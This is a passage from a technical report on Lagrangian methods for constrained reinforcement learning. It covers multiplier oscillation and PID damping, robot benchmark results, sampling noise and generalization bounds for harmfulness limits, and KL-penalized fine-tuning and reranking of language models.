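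Suppose training starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0. The policy shifts towards A because the penalty for violations is still small. This pushes the cost above the limit, so λ begins to rise, but p keeps growing until λ reaches 1, when the violation is largest. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it is far above 1 when p returns to 0.5. The penalty is now too large, so p drops well below 0.5, and the same thing happens in reverse. These swings occur because the multiplier is a running total of past violations, which doesn't account for whether the violation is already shrinking.

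With very small steps, these swings never die down, because the quantity

a(λ − 1)²/2 + b ln cosh(z/2)

stays constant. If the two speeds are equal, p swings between about 0.10 and 0.90 while λ swings between 0 and 2. The average cost over a full cycle is exactly 0.5, so the run satisfies the limit on average, but the worst policy exceeds it by 0.4. With larger steps taken at the same time, the swings grow.

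The relative speed matters too. If the policy moves ten times faster than the multiplier, p climbs above 0.9999 before turning back, which is close to the way dual descent jumps between A and B. If the multiplier moves 100 times faster than the policy, p stays between 0.45 and 0.55. In this example, then, the slow multiplier that convergence proofs favour produces the larger violations. (A fast multiplier has its own drawback when the cost measurements are noisy.)

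In Lu and colleagues' experiment with a constrained two-action problem, the policies from Ding and colleagues' method also keep oscillating.

### Damping the multiplier

One remedy comes from control engineering. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed treating the multiplier as the output of a PID controller, which combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. With ξ for the current excess cost, the rule is

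λ = max(0, K_P ξ + K_I I + K_D Δ).

I is the running total of ξ, with a floor at zero. Δ is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer sets the three K's. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary update with step size K_I. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation appears and lowers it as soon as the violation shrinks. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the limit.

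In the two-action example, the proportional term alone stops the cycle. It makes the previously constant quantity above, now written with the integral part K_I I in place of λ, fall at a rate of abK_P(p − 0.5)². The swings shrink until p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the optimal mixture. How fast they shrink depends heavily on K_P. If both speeds are 0.01 per round, small swings die out fastest when K_P is about 4, which is 400 times K_I.

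Optimistic methods also anticipate the next violation. An optimistic multiplier update is

λ ← λ + η(2ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁),

so it extrapolates from the last two measurements. Adding up these updates from the start gives η times the running total plus η times the latest excess. Apart from the floor at zero, this is a PID controller with K_P = K_I = η and no derivative term, so its damping is weak when η is small.

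In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues introduced ReLOAD, which applies this kind of extrapolation to the policy as well as the multiplier. In their comparison of theoretical results, Lu and colleagues list ReLOAD with a guarantee for the final policy under any number of constraints, but no stated rate.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). A standard ADRC controller predicts the next measurement from a simple model of how its output affects the system. It attributes any prediction error to an outside disturbance, updates a running estimate of that disturbance, and adds a term to its output to cancel it. Here the output is the multiplier and the measurement is the cost. According to the paper, ADRC needs a less precise model and less tuning than PID. The approach is plausible for policy training,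 where the cost changes for many reasons besides the multiplier, most obviously that the policy is still learning. But the disturbance estimate also depends on past measurements, so it too can be late.

Lu and colleagues take a different route and change the problem so that the cycle has a natural resting point. They add an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and make the multiplier shrink slightly in every round:

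λ ← (1 − βμ)λ + β(C(π) − d),

where β is the step size and μ the strength of the shrinkage. The multiplier then settles where the excess cost equals μλ, so a small violation remains. With μ = 0.01 and a multiplier near 1, it is about 0.01.

The proof also connects the two ways of training. A small change in the multiplier moves the best policy only slightly, so a policy that was nearly optimal in the last round needs little further training to become nearly optimal again. Once the policy is close to optimal, each natural gradient step reduces the error to roughly its square. The bound on total gradient evaluations, which is of order ε^(−(2 + 3/2^k)), therefore depends strongly on k, the number of policy steps per multiplier update.

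| Policy steps per multiplier update | Exponent of 1/ε | Evaluations for ε = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 million |
| 2 | 2.75 | about 320,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | about 56,000 |
| Enough to solve each problem almost exactly | 2 | 10,000 |

Under these bounds, most of the benefit of dual descent comes from the second and third policy steps. The result applies to the final policy of the run, which is the one people deploy. It assumes exact gradients, a separate probability for every state and action, and an initial policy that is already close to optimal for the first multiplier.

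In a small tabular experiment, Lu and colleagues compared their method, using one policy step per update, with ReLOAD and four other methods with final-policy guarantees. They tuned every method by grid search and kept only settings whose final violation was at most 0.001. Their method approached zero reward loss and zero violation fastest, without oscillating. They leave large control tasks to future work.

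For networks, a guarantee on the final policy requires a much smaller ε_bias than a guarantee on the average. Bounds on the average contain √ε_bias, so an error of 0.01 requires an ε_bias of about 0.0001. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a guarantee on the final policy for a general class of policies. According to Lu and colleagues, it requires an ε_bias of order ε⁶, or 10⁻¹² for the same error. Their own guarantee for log-linear policies requires only ε⁴, or 10⁻⁸, but it defines ε_bias as a maximum error rather than a mean squared error.

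### Eight robot tasks

None of these theorems describes the software that most engineers use, which combines a general-purpose algorithm, a neural network and one of the simple multiplier updates. Researchers usually test such software on simulated robots with a safety cost, following the example of OpenAI's Safety Gym from 2019. In the experiments published with Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did well compared with other safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

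*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) uses eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four of them, a small robot moves around a plane and must circle an area, reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding certain objects or areas. In the other four, simulated bodies with two or more joints (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) must move forward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. The main experiments use PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm.

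For each task, the study trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then with automatically updated multipliers at two cost limits. It repeated each setting ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

Plotting return against cost for all the fixed weights gives an empirical frontier, whose shape differs widely between tasks. In the circling task, return rises steeply with the permitted cost up to about 20 and hardly at all after that. In the button task, return rises at a nearly constant rate. For the Hopper, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again.

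The best weight, where the cost curve crosses the limit, also depends on the task and the limit. At a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 for pushing to 4.33 for pressing buttons. Lowering the limit to 10 raised the best weight in all four navigation tasks, to 2.24 for pushing and 7.95 for buttons. This agrees with the theory, in which a stricter limit never lowers the best weight.

These weights are not quite the multipliers in the theory, however. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient in every update to the same length as the reward gradient, so a weight of 1 always balances the two. This makes weights easier to compare between tasks, but the actual multiplier is the weight times a factor that changes during training, so it varies even when the weight is fixed.

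### Automatic updates against the best fixed weight

The table shows the average return and cost in the last 5 percent of training for the four speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Best fixed weight: return, cost | Gradient update: return, cost | PID update: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292, 6.3 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |
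| HalfCheetah | 2,862, 4.8 | 2,746, 22.3 | 2,965, 16.8 |
| Ant | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |

Policies trained with fixed weights left most of the permitted cost unused, even though Spoor and colleagues had chosen the weights to hit the limit. The same happened in the circling task, where the average cost was 4.75. Policies trained with automatic updates came much closer to the limit and usually earned more reward, but three of the eight average costs in the last two columns are slightly above the limit of 25.

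At a limit of 400, the ranking changed. On HalfCheetah, the fixed weight did best, with a return of 4,089 compared with 2,940 for gradient updates and 3,366 for PID, and its cost was 284. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the fixed weight had the highest return but exceeded the limit. No method was consistently best across the eight tasks. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing any Lagrangian method at several limits, including at least one in a steep part of each task's frontier and one in a flat part. They also ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, since individual runs often exceed the limit even when the average meets it.

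In an earlier version of the study, which used the four navigation tasks, gradient updates matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to how differently training proceeds when the weight can change. If training always found the best policy for its final weight, earlier changes in the weight would affect only which of several tied policies it found. The result therefore suggests that these runs often end in policies that are not optimal for any weight.

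The study provides less evidence about PID than it seems to. In the earlier version, Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID can reduce oscillation but needs careful tuning, so it moves the stability problem instead of solving it. The eight-task comparison tests only one PID setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, while the gradient update uses a step size of 0.035. Under the stated rules, an excess cost of 10 raises the multiplier by 0.35 in a round of gradient updates but by only 0.001 through the integral term. Smoother training could therefore come simply from a multiplier that moves 350 times more slowly. Because K_P equals K_I, the proportional term adds at most one extra round of accumulation, so this setting amounts to an optimistic update with a very small step.

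### Telling a duality gap from failed training

When a constrained run earns disappointing reward, the cause could be a duality gap over the policies the network can represent, a network that cannot represent a good policy, or training that failed to find one. The only experiment in this report that separates these causes is the small bridge grid of Paternain and colleagues, where an exact route search replaced policy training and the gap disappeared. No comparable search exists for the robot tasks, because computing either P_θ* or D_θ* requires finding the best weights for a network.

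The robot results can still rule out some causes. With gradient updates and a cost limit of 25, the Ant policies had an average return of 3,387 at a cost of about 28. With a limit of 400, the average return was only 2,727 at a cost of 323. The first group had a higher return and a lower cost, so its average Lagrangian value is higher at every multiplier. Training under the looser limit therefore failed to maximize the Lagrangian, whatever the multiplier was. A duality gap cannot explain this, and neither can the network's size, since the same network represented the better policies. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in return is about twice its standard error over ten runs.

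The Hopper's frontier is steep, then flat, then steep again. This shape is not concave, so choosing at random between a low-cost and a high-cost policy would beat the policies in the middle. Exact training with a fixed multiplier λ would not produce those middle points, because the policy that maximizes R − λC is never worse on that objective than a random choice between two other policies from the same class. The points must come from inexact training, the changing multiplier, or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied to the curve, so they are not evidence of a duality gap.

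A small comparison in the circling task also suggests that an empirical frontier depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as on the network. With hidden layers of the same size, Spoor and colleagues obtained a frontier with a worse trade-off from a second algorithm, SAC, than from PPO, although from only five runs.

In finite problems, linear programming gives the unrestricted optimum P* exactly, which would allow a more informative test. Because D_θ* is at most P*, the network's duality gap is at most the difference between P* and the reward of any network policy that meets the limit. A small difference would therefore prove that the gap is small, even if the policy is not the best one the network can represent, but a large difference would leave all three explanations open.

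## How sampling noise affects the guarantee

Nobody can compute a large network's expected cost exactly, so training estimates it by averaging over a batch of sampled behaviour. The estimation error is the difference between this average and the true expected cost. It is separate from the duality gap, which is defined using exact expectations.

In the two-action example with a limit of 0.01, mixing closes the duality gap, so P* and D* both equal 0.01. A policy that picks A 1.5 percent of the time exceeds the limit by 50 percent. But in 22 percent of batches of 512 decisions, it picks A five times or fewer, so its measured rate falls below the 1 percent limit. A designer who relies on one of these batches will accept a policy that breaks the limit, even though strong duality holds.

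### A 1 percent limit and 512 responses

Suppose that at most 1 percent of a language model's responses may be harmful, and that each training round scores 512 independent responses as harmful or harmless. A policy exactly at the limit produces 5.12 harmful responses per round on average, with a standard deviation of √(512 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.3. The multiplier should stay constant, but it moves in every round because no batch can contain exactly 5.12 harmful responses. It rises in about 40 percent of rounds and falls in the rest. The rises are larger on average, which balances the more frequent falls.

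For a policy near the limit, the multiplier often moves in the wrong direction.

| True rate of harmful responses | Average number in 512 | Chance that the multiplier moves the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4.1 | 23% |
| 1.2% | 6.1 | 42% |
| 1.5% | 7.7 | 22% |
| 2% | 10.2 | 6% |

These figures assume independent responses, but algorithms such as GRPO sample several responses to each prompt, and a prompt that produces one harmful response often produces more. With eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation rises from 2.3 to 4.8.

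The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At a true rate of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.44 percentage points for 512 independent responses, 0.22 for 2,048 and 0.10 for 10,000. The relative error depends mainly on the number of violations in the sample, and an error of about a tenth of the limit requires roughly 100 violations. A limit of 0.1 percent would therefore need about 100,000 responses for the same relative accuracy.

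### What averaging and slower updates cost

Another option, which takes less compute, is to reuse earlier batches. Averaging the last 20 batches of 512 gives about the accuracy of 10,000 responses, but most come from older versions of the policy. If the harmful rate is rising by 0.1 percentage points per round, the average lags by 0.95 points, so it reaches the 1 percent limit when the true rate is already 1.95 percent.

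*Safe RLHF* (2023) estimates the excess cost J with a moving average of cost-model scores and adds αλJ to the logarithm of the multiplier λ. It sets α to 0.01 in the first of three fine-tuning rounds and 0.04 in the other two. Each update changes λ by roughly αλ²J. If λ has drifted down to 0.1 during a long safe period, a new violation therefore raises it by about 100 times less than the same violation would if λ were 1.

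A smaller step size also reduces noise but slows the multiplier's response. Suppose the true rate is 2 percent and the multiplier needs to rise by 1. With a step size of 5, this takes about 20 rounds, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. A quarter of that step size halves the noise but takes 80 rounds. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes swings between violations and excessive caution during training to this kind of delay.

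PID control reacts faster, but it also passes more noise to the multiplier. The derivative term in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) counts only increases in cost. When the true rate is constant at 1 percent, half of the changes between batches of 512 are increases. With decreases counted as zero, the average change is about 0.25 percentage points, so without further smoothing the derivative term keeps pushing the multiplier up.

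### A guarantee for every network at once

The discussion so far assumes that the policy is fixed before the sample is drawn. Training instead searches for a policy that does well on the sample, so the chosen policy may look safer than it is. During fine-tuning, a language model generates new responses in every round, but the prompts usually come from a fixed collection. A model can meet the limit on those prompts and exceed it on new ones.

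Chamon and colleagues prove a generalization theorem for this problem in supervised learning. As in their bound on the duality gap, they minimize one average loss while keeping m others below limits cᵢ. They replace every expectation in the dual problem with an average over data, and call the resulting optimal value D̂*. With probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ,

|P* − D̂*| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ),

and at least one network that minimizes the sampled Lagrangian at the sampled problem's optimal multipliers satisfies

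expected loss i ≤ cᵢ + ζᵢ for every constraint i.

- ζᵢ bounds the difference between the average loss on the data and the true expected loss, for all settings of the weights at once. ζ is the largest of these bounds. It falls with sample size and rises with the complexity of the network class.
- Mν is the parametrization error from the duality-gap bound, and more data does not reduce it.
- Δ is the largest of three sums of optimal multipliers. It cannot exceed B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss and ξ is the slack that strict feasibility provides.

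If M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.01 and Δ = 5, the optimal value can be off by 0.12 and the constraint by 0.01. With a 1 percent limit, the true rate could therefore be 2 percent.

The bound on the violation does not depend on ν or the multipliers, so a crude network or a strict limit weakens the guarantee on the loss but not the one on the violation. The violation bound for each constraint does depend on how many samples that constraint applies to. If a limit applies only to medical questions, and these make up 1 percent of the data, the sampling error on that limit is about ten times as large as for a limit on all questions.

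The theorem guarantees only that some minimizer nearly meets the limits, so primal recovery remains a problem. Chamon and colleagues also bound the violation for a network drawn at random from all those in a training run. Their bound adds a term proportional to 1/(ηT), where η is the multiplier's step size and T is the number of rounds. Their bound on the loss requires η to be at most 2ζ/(mB²), where ζ is the sampling error and m is the number of constraints. With one constraint, B = 1 and ζ = 0.01, η can be at most 0.02. Halving the sampling error also halves this maximum, so more precise guarantees need more rounds as well as more data.

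More data does not always help. In an example by Chamon and colleagues, two models meet the constraints, one with an expected loss of 1/16 and the other with 1/8. But each constraint holds with no slack for at least one of the models. Whatever the sample size, random error in the measured constraints almost surely excludes the better model, so solving the constrained problem on the sample gives the worse one. With large samples, the value of the sampled dual problem is close to 1/8 half of the time and close to 1/16 otherwise. The theorem avoids such cases by requiring slack in both the true and the sampled problem.

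### Whether large networks are too complex

One standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples on which a class of models can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures. Using it, Chamon and colleagues obtain

ζᵢ = B √((1 + ln(4(2N)^d / δ)) / N)

for N samples. With B = 1, d = 10, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the error is about 0.10. That is useless for a 1 percent limit, although the same data would measure one fixed policy to within about 0.001. If d were a million, an error of 0.01 would take about 270 billion samples.

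Other bounds can be much tighter. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtains informative bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters by compressing them heavily, which reduces the number of distinct models the bound has to cover. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) extends this to a model with 70 billion parameters and milder compression. Size alone therefore does not rule out a useful guarantee. But these results bound how well a compressed model predicts text, not how harmful its responses are.

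### Testing the finished policy

A designer can avoid the complexity term by testing the finished policy on prompts held out from training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method limits the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the policy is likely to pass the test. It then uses the held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and returns "No Solution Found" if the bound is too high.

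When the sample is small, such a test can be hard to pass even for a policy whose true rate is below the limit. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, an exact test allows at most 1 harmful response in a sample of 512, or at most 83 in a sample of 10,000. A policy with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass only 27 percent of the time with 512 responses, but almost always with 10,000.

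HC-RLHF uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. That assumption is more plausible for its continuous cost scores than for rare yes-or-no outcomes. In the 512-response example, a t-test would allow two harmful responses, and a policy exactly at the limit would pass 11 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, but passing a test based on it would require about 15,000 responses with none harmful.

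In 30 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a 10 percent allowed chance of returning an unsafe policy, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe policies. This is only just enough evidence that the failure rate is within the limit, because the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 9.5 percent. In single runs on a 3-billion-parameter model at five cost thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, the algorithm as printed checks whether the average cost is below zero even when the threshold is lower. The guarantee applies only if the algorithm first subtracts the threshold from the cost.

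The guarantee assumes that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts and that the cost model's scores are accurate. It also covers only one test. If a designer tests ten policies that are exactly at the limit, each on new data and each with a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40 percent of the time.

### Why zero violation needs more data

Learning a policy takes many more episodes when no constraint violation is allowed than when small violations are. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies finite problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. If the reward shortfall and the violation may each be up to ε, its algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for problems without constraints. If no violation is allowed, the algorithm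 needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) episodes, where ξ is the margin by which the most cautious policy satisfies the constraints.

The extra factor H²/ξ² comes from the safety margin. To rule out violations, the algorithm aims for a stricter limit, and each unit of tightening can reduce the reward by up to H/ξ. The estimates must therefore be H/ξ times as accurate, which requires (H/ξ)² times as much data. For a single response (H = 1) and a 1 percent limit, ξ is at most 0.01, so the factor is at least 10,000. This is a worst case, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/ξ² in discounted problems.

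### Adding a confidence margin to preference data

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses a margin of this kind when the only data is a fixed set of human comparisons. Each comparison records which of two responses is better on each of two criteria, such as helpfulness and safety. The goal is to maximize the average score on one criterion while keeping the other above a minimum. A KL penalty gives each multiplier exactly one best policy, so the method only has to search for the multiplier.

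1. It estimates both scoring functions from the comparisons and calculates a margin ε₂. With high probability, the constrained score is within ε₂ of its true value for every prompt and response.
2. It raises the required minimum by ε₂. If the policy for a multiplier of zero already meets the stricter requirement, the method returns that policy.
3. Otherwise, it checks whether always picking the response with the highest constrained score would leave slack. If so, it uses the slack to calculate an upper limit R on the multiplier. If not, it stops without returning a policy.
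4. It repeatedly halves the range from 0 to R, always keeping an upper end that meets the stricter requirement, and returns the policy for the final upper end.

If the error bounds hold, the returned policy fully meets the original requirement. Suppose both scores have an error of at most 0.05, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and R is 5. After many halvings, the reward loss is at most about 0.51, of which 0.50 comes from the constraint's margin. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the loss from the margin.

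The theorem covers unrestricted policies over a finite set of responses. It assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, that the compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space, and that the true scores are linear in fixed features. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary satisfies the first condition, but some responses are so unlikely that they will never appear in the data. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that adding a linear output layer to a frozen network does not make the true scores linear, and that the confidence bound doesn't automatically cover jointly trained reward models. The method also needs exact averages over prompts and responses, which are infeasible to compute for free-form text.

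The experiment doesn't test the certificate, because it used no margin and judged the policy by the learned scores. The policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt, and its estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data. A margin computed from the basic error formula would have been useless. The formula contains a factor of about e^(2B), where B bounds the size of the scoring parameters. The fitted value of about 116 makes this factor roughly 10¹⁰⁰, so the margin defaults to its maximum of 2B, or 232. Even the simplest version of the coverage condition would need at least 132,000 comparisons for the experiment's 768 features at 95 percent confidence, and the experiment used about 74,000 for training.

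### Learning without a reward model

A learned score can be wrong where comparisons are scarce. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) avoid using a learned score by asking people for judgments during training. They show several evaluators the same two episodes and convert the share who prefer one of them into a difference in reward. Under the usual logistic model of preferences, a 73 percent preference corresponds to a difference of 1. For the constraint, evaluators judge whether a single episode is harmless, and the share who say it is harmless is used to estimate how far the episode is from the limit. The multiplier update uses the average of these estimates.

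After T rounds with M evaluators per question and episodes of length H, the average reward shortfall and the average violation are both at most of order

1/√T + L √(ln M / M) + γ^H/(1 − γ).

The middle term remains no matter how many episodes the evaluators see, because the conversion from shares to rewards is curved, which turns random error in the shares into bias. L is the steepest slope of that conversion. If total rewards can differ by 10, the logistic model gives an L of about 22,000, so the bound is still in the thousands even with 256 evaluators.

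Liu, Kline and Wei assume a separate probability for every state and action, which lets them use the theorem of Paternain and colleagues to rule out a duality gap. Their faster algorithm also has to start episodes from every state and every state-action pair. In a test with ten states, four actions and simulated evaluators, going from 16 to 64 evaluators improved this algorithm's reward, but 256 gave almost no further gain, and the constraint violation hardly depended on the number of evaluators. A second algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, which needs fewer questions per round, but its optimization error shrinks only as T^(−1/4).

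Even this small problem would require a prohibitive number of human judgments. To keep the faster algorithm's overall error at order 1/√T, M must grow like T ln T. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then takes about 75 billion judgments. A language model can easily be restarted from any partial text, but covering every partial text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 125 trillion three-token beginnings. A network also fails to satisfy the theorem's policy assumption, because it shares its weights across all these states. Liu, Kline and Wei leave deep networks to future work.

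## What the KL penalty changes for language models

Most constrained fine-tuning of language models includes a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. Engineers use the penalty to preserve text quality and to keep training from exploiting errors in the reward model. Like an entropy bonus, it also removes the ties that made primal recovery difficult, and it lets designers calculate the right multiplier before training. Both results hold for unrestricted policies but may not hold for a neural network.

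### One best policy for each multiplier

The penalty is β times the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where E averages over prompts x and over the policy's responses y. The constrained problem becomes

maximize R(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A whole response counts as a single action here, so averaging the response probabilities of two policies also averages their rewards and costs. The proof therefore doesn't need occupation measures. The KL divergence is convex, so the averaged policy's penalty is at most the average of the two policies' penalties. This makes the problem convex over response distributions, and strict feasibility then guarantees a zero duality gap.

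For a given multiplier, the best policy reweights the reference model's responses:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

The divisor Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The proof in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* amounts to rewriting the Lagrangian, which now includes the penalty, as

L(π, λ) = D(λ) − β KL(π‖π_λ), where D(λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)] + λd.

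The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So π_λ is the only maximizer, and the second formula gives the dual function in closed form. The dual function's slope is d − C(π_λ). Its second derivative is the variance of the cost among π_λ's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. The cost of π_λ therefore never rises as λ rises, and a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit.

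In the two-action example, suppose the reference model picks A with probability 0.8, β is 0.5 and the limit is still 0.5.

| λ | Chance of A under the best policy | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.731 |

The dual function is smallest at λ = 1 + 0.5 ln 4, or about 1.69, where the best policy is the mixture that meets the limit exactly. This policy earns a reward of 0.5 and has a penalty of about 0.112, for a net value of 0.388. The dual function has the same value there, so the duality gap is zero. At λ = 1, every policy tied without the penalty, but the reference model is the only best policy with it, because λ cancels A's reward and leaves only the penalty. The additional 0.69 in λ offsets the reference model's preference for A.

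As with an entropy bonus, a weaker penalty makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. If λ is 0.1 too high, the chance of A falls by about 5 percentage points here, but by about 38 points when β is 0.05.

With several constraints, the best policy is still unique, but the multipliers may not be. If two constraints use the same scorer and the same limit, for example, only the sum of their multipliers matters. Huang and colleagues show that the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone.

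### Calculating the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues use the closed form to find the multiplier from the reference model's own responses. They call the method one-shot because the model then needs only one training run:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the reference model, and score each response for reward and cost. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each.
2. For a trial multiplier, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), rescale the weights for each prompt so that they add up to 1, and compute the weighted average cost. This estimates the cost of π_λ, although nobody has trained that policy yet.
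3. Raise λ if the estimate is above the limit, lower it if the estimate is below, and repeat until it settles.
4. Fine-tune the model once, with r − λc as the reward.

The second and third steps need only arithmetic on stored scores, so a designer can reuse the same responses to try other limits or values of β.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on pairs of responses. The combined reward determines how likely each response is to be labeled "preferred", and the network learns to make preferred responses more likely relative to the reference model. With enough data and a network that can represent every policy, DPO produces π_λ. If the network can't represent every policy, DPO may produce a different policy from the one that maximizes the Lagrangian.

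Huang and colleagues also describe a version for designers who have human comparisons but no scoring models. It first fine-tunes one model for helpfulness alone and another for safety alone, then scores each response by how much each fine-tuning changed its log-probability. This version performed slightly worse, which they attribute mainly to errors in those two models.

The estimate in the second step is biased if there are too few responses per prompt. In the two-action example, with many prompts but only five responses to each, all five responses are A for about a third of the prompts, so no reweighting can lower the estimated cost there. The multiplier settles at about 2.04 instead of 1.69, and the resulting policy picks A only 33 percent of the time, although the limit allows 50 percent. Huang and colleagues saw the same tendency with a real model. Below about 100 responses per prompt,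 the multiplier was too large, especially for strict limits. About 600 prompts were enough for it to stabilize.

Errors in the learned scores matter more as the policy moves further from the reference model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the difference between the safety scores of two reference-model responses. The true safety gain can then fall short of its target by up to

ε (1 + √W) / √2,

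where W is the reference model's average of (π/π_ref)². If fine-tuning raises one response from 1 in 10,000 to half of all responses, the possible shortfall is about 36ε. An error on a response that the reference model rarely gives has little effect on ε, but it can have a large effect on the new policy.

To test the method, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with multipliers calculated for eight safety targets. The gains on test prompts were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met the constraints. The same cost model produced the scores for training and testing, so the test checks the calculation and the training but not the cost model.

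### Reweighting responses without training

Since π_λ only reweights the reference model's responses, we can sample from it without training a network. We draw a response from the reference model, accept it with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), and repeat until one is accepted. In the two-action example at λ = 1.69, we accept every B and a quarter of the A's. The accepted responses are then half A and half B, as required, and each takes 2.5 attempts on average.

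This procedure has no parametrization error, but it can take far too much computation. If the best possible response scores 10 points more than a typical one and β is 0.1, the procedure accepts the typical response with probability e^(−100). If the reference model rarely gives much better responses, the procedure will almost never accept any response.

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, uses a fixed number of attempts instead. It calculates λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For a new prompt, it draws 20 responses from the unchanged reference model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. No network has to represent π_λ, so this also avoids parametrization error in the usual sense. However, the best of 20 responses is not a draw from π_λ. In the two-action example at λ = 1.69, B scores higher than A, so LARA would return A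 only if all 20 responses were A. It would therefore pick A about 1 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The paper treats this λ as the solution of the constrained problem for such samplers, but the guarantee applies only to π_λ.

In the paper's experiments, LARA still kept to the limit. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, as the limit on the average cost score fell from −3.5 to −4, −4.25 and −4.5, the multiplier rose from 0.07 to 0.6, 1.7 and 17.4, and the measured cost was at most 0.14 below each limit. No multiplier was enough to meet a limit of −5, because reranking can at best pick the safest of the 20 candidates.

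This accuracy probably arises because the calibration also uses 20 responses per prompt. If β is small compared with the differences in score, almost all the weight falls on the best of the 20, so the calibration effectively predicts the cost of best-of-20 sampling. This would also explain the paper's advice to draw at least as many responses in deployment as in calibration. LARA also adds a safety margin by repeating the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the calibration data and using a multiplier near the top of the resulting range. The margin is meant to cover differences between the calibration prompts and those of real users, but the paper does not prove that it does.

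The paper's bound on the error in λ is far too loose to be useful. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.5, and the search covers multipliers up to 2, one term of the bound is about 13 billion divided by the square root of the number of responses per prompt. Getting this term below 1 would take more than 10²⁰ responses per prompt. The term also grows exponentially as β shrinks.

Other decoding methods avoid generating 20 complete responses by using the same multiplier to adjust each next-token probability. To reproduce π_λ exactly, the decoder would have to weight each token by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue the response. That average is infeasible to compute, so these methods use approximate scores for unfinished text. Their responses were safer than the untuned reference model's but scored lower for helpfulness.

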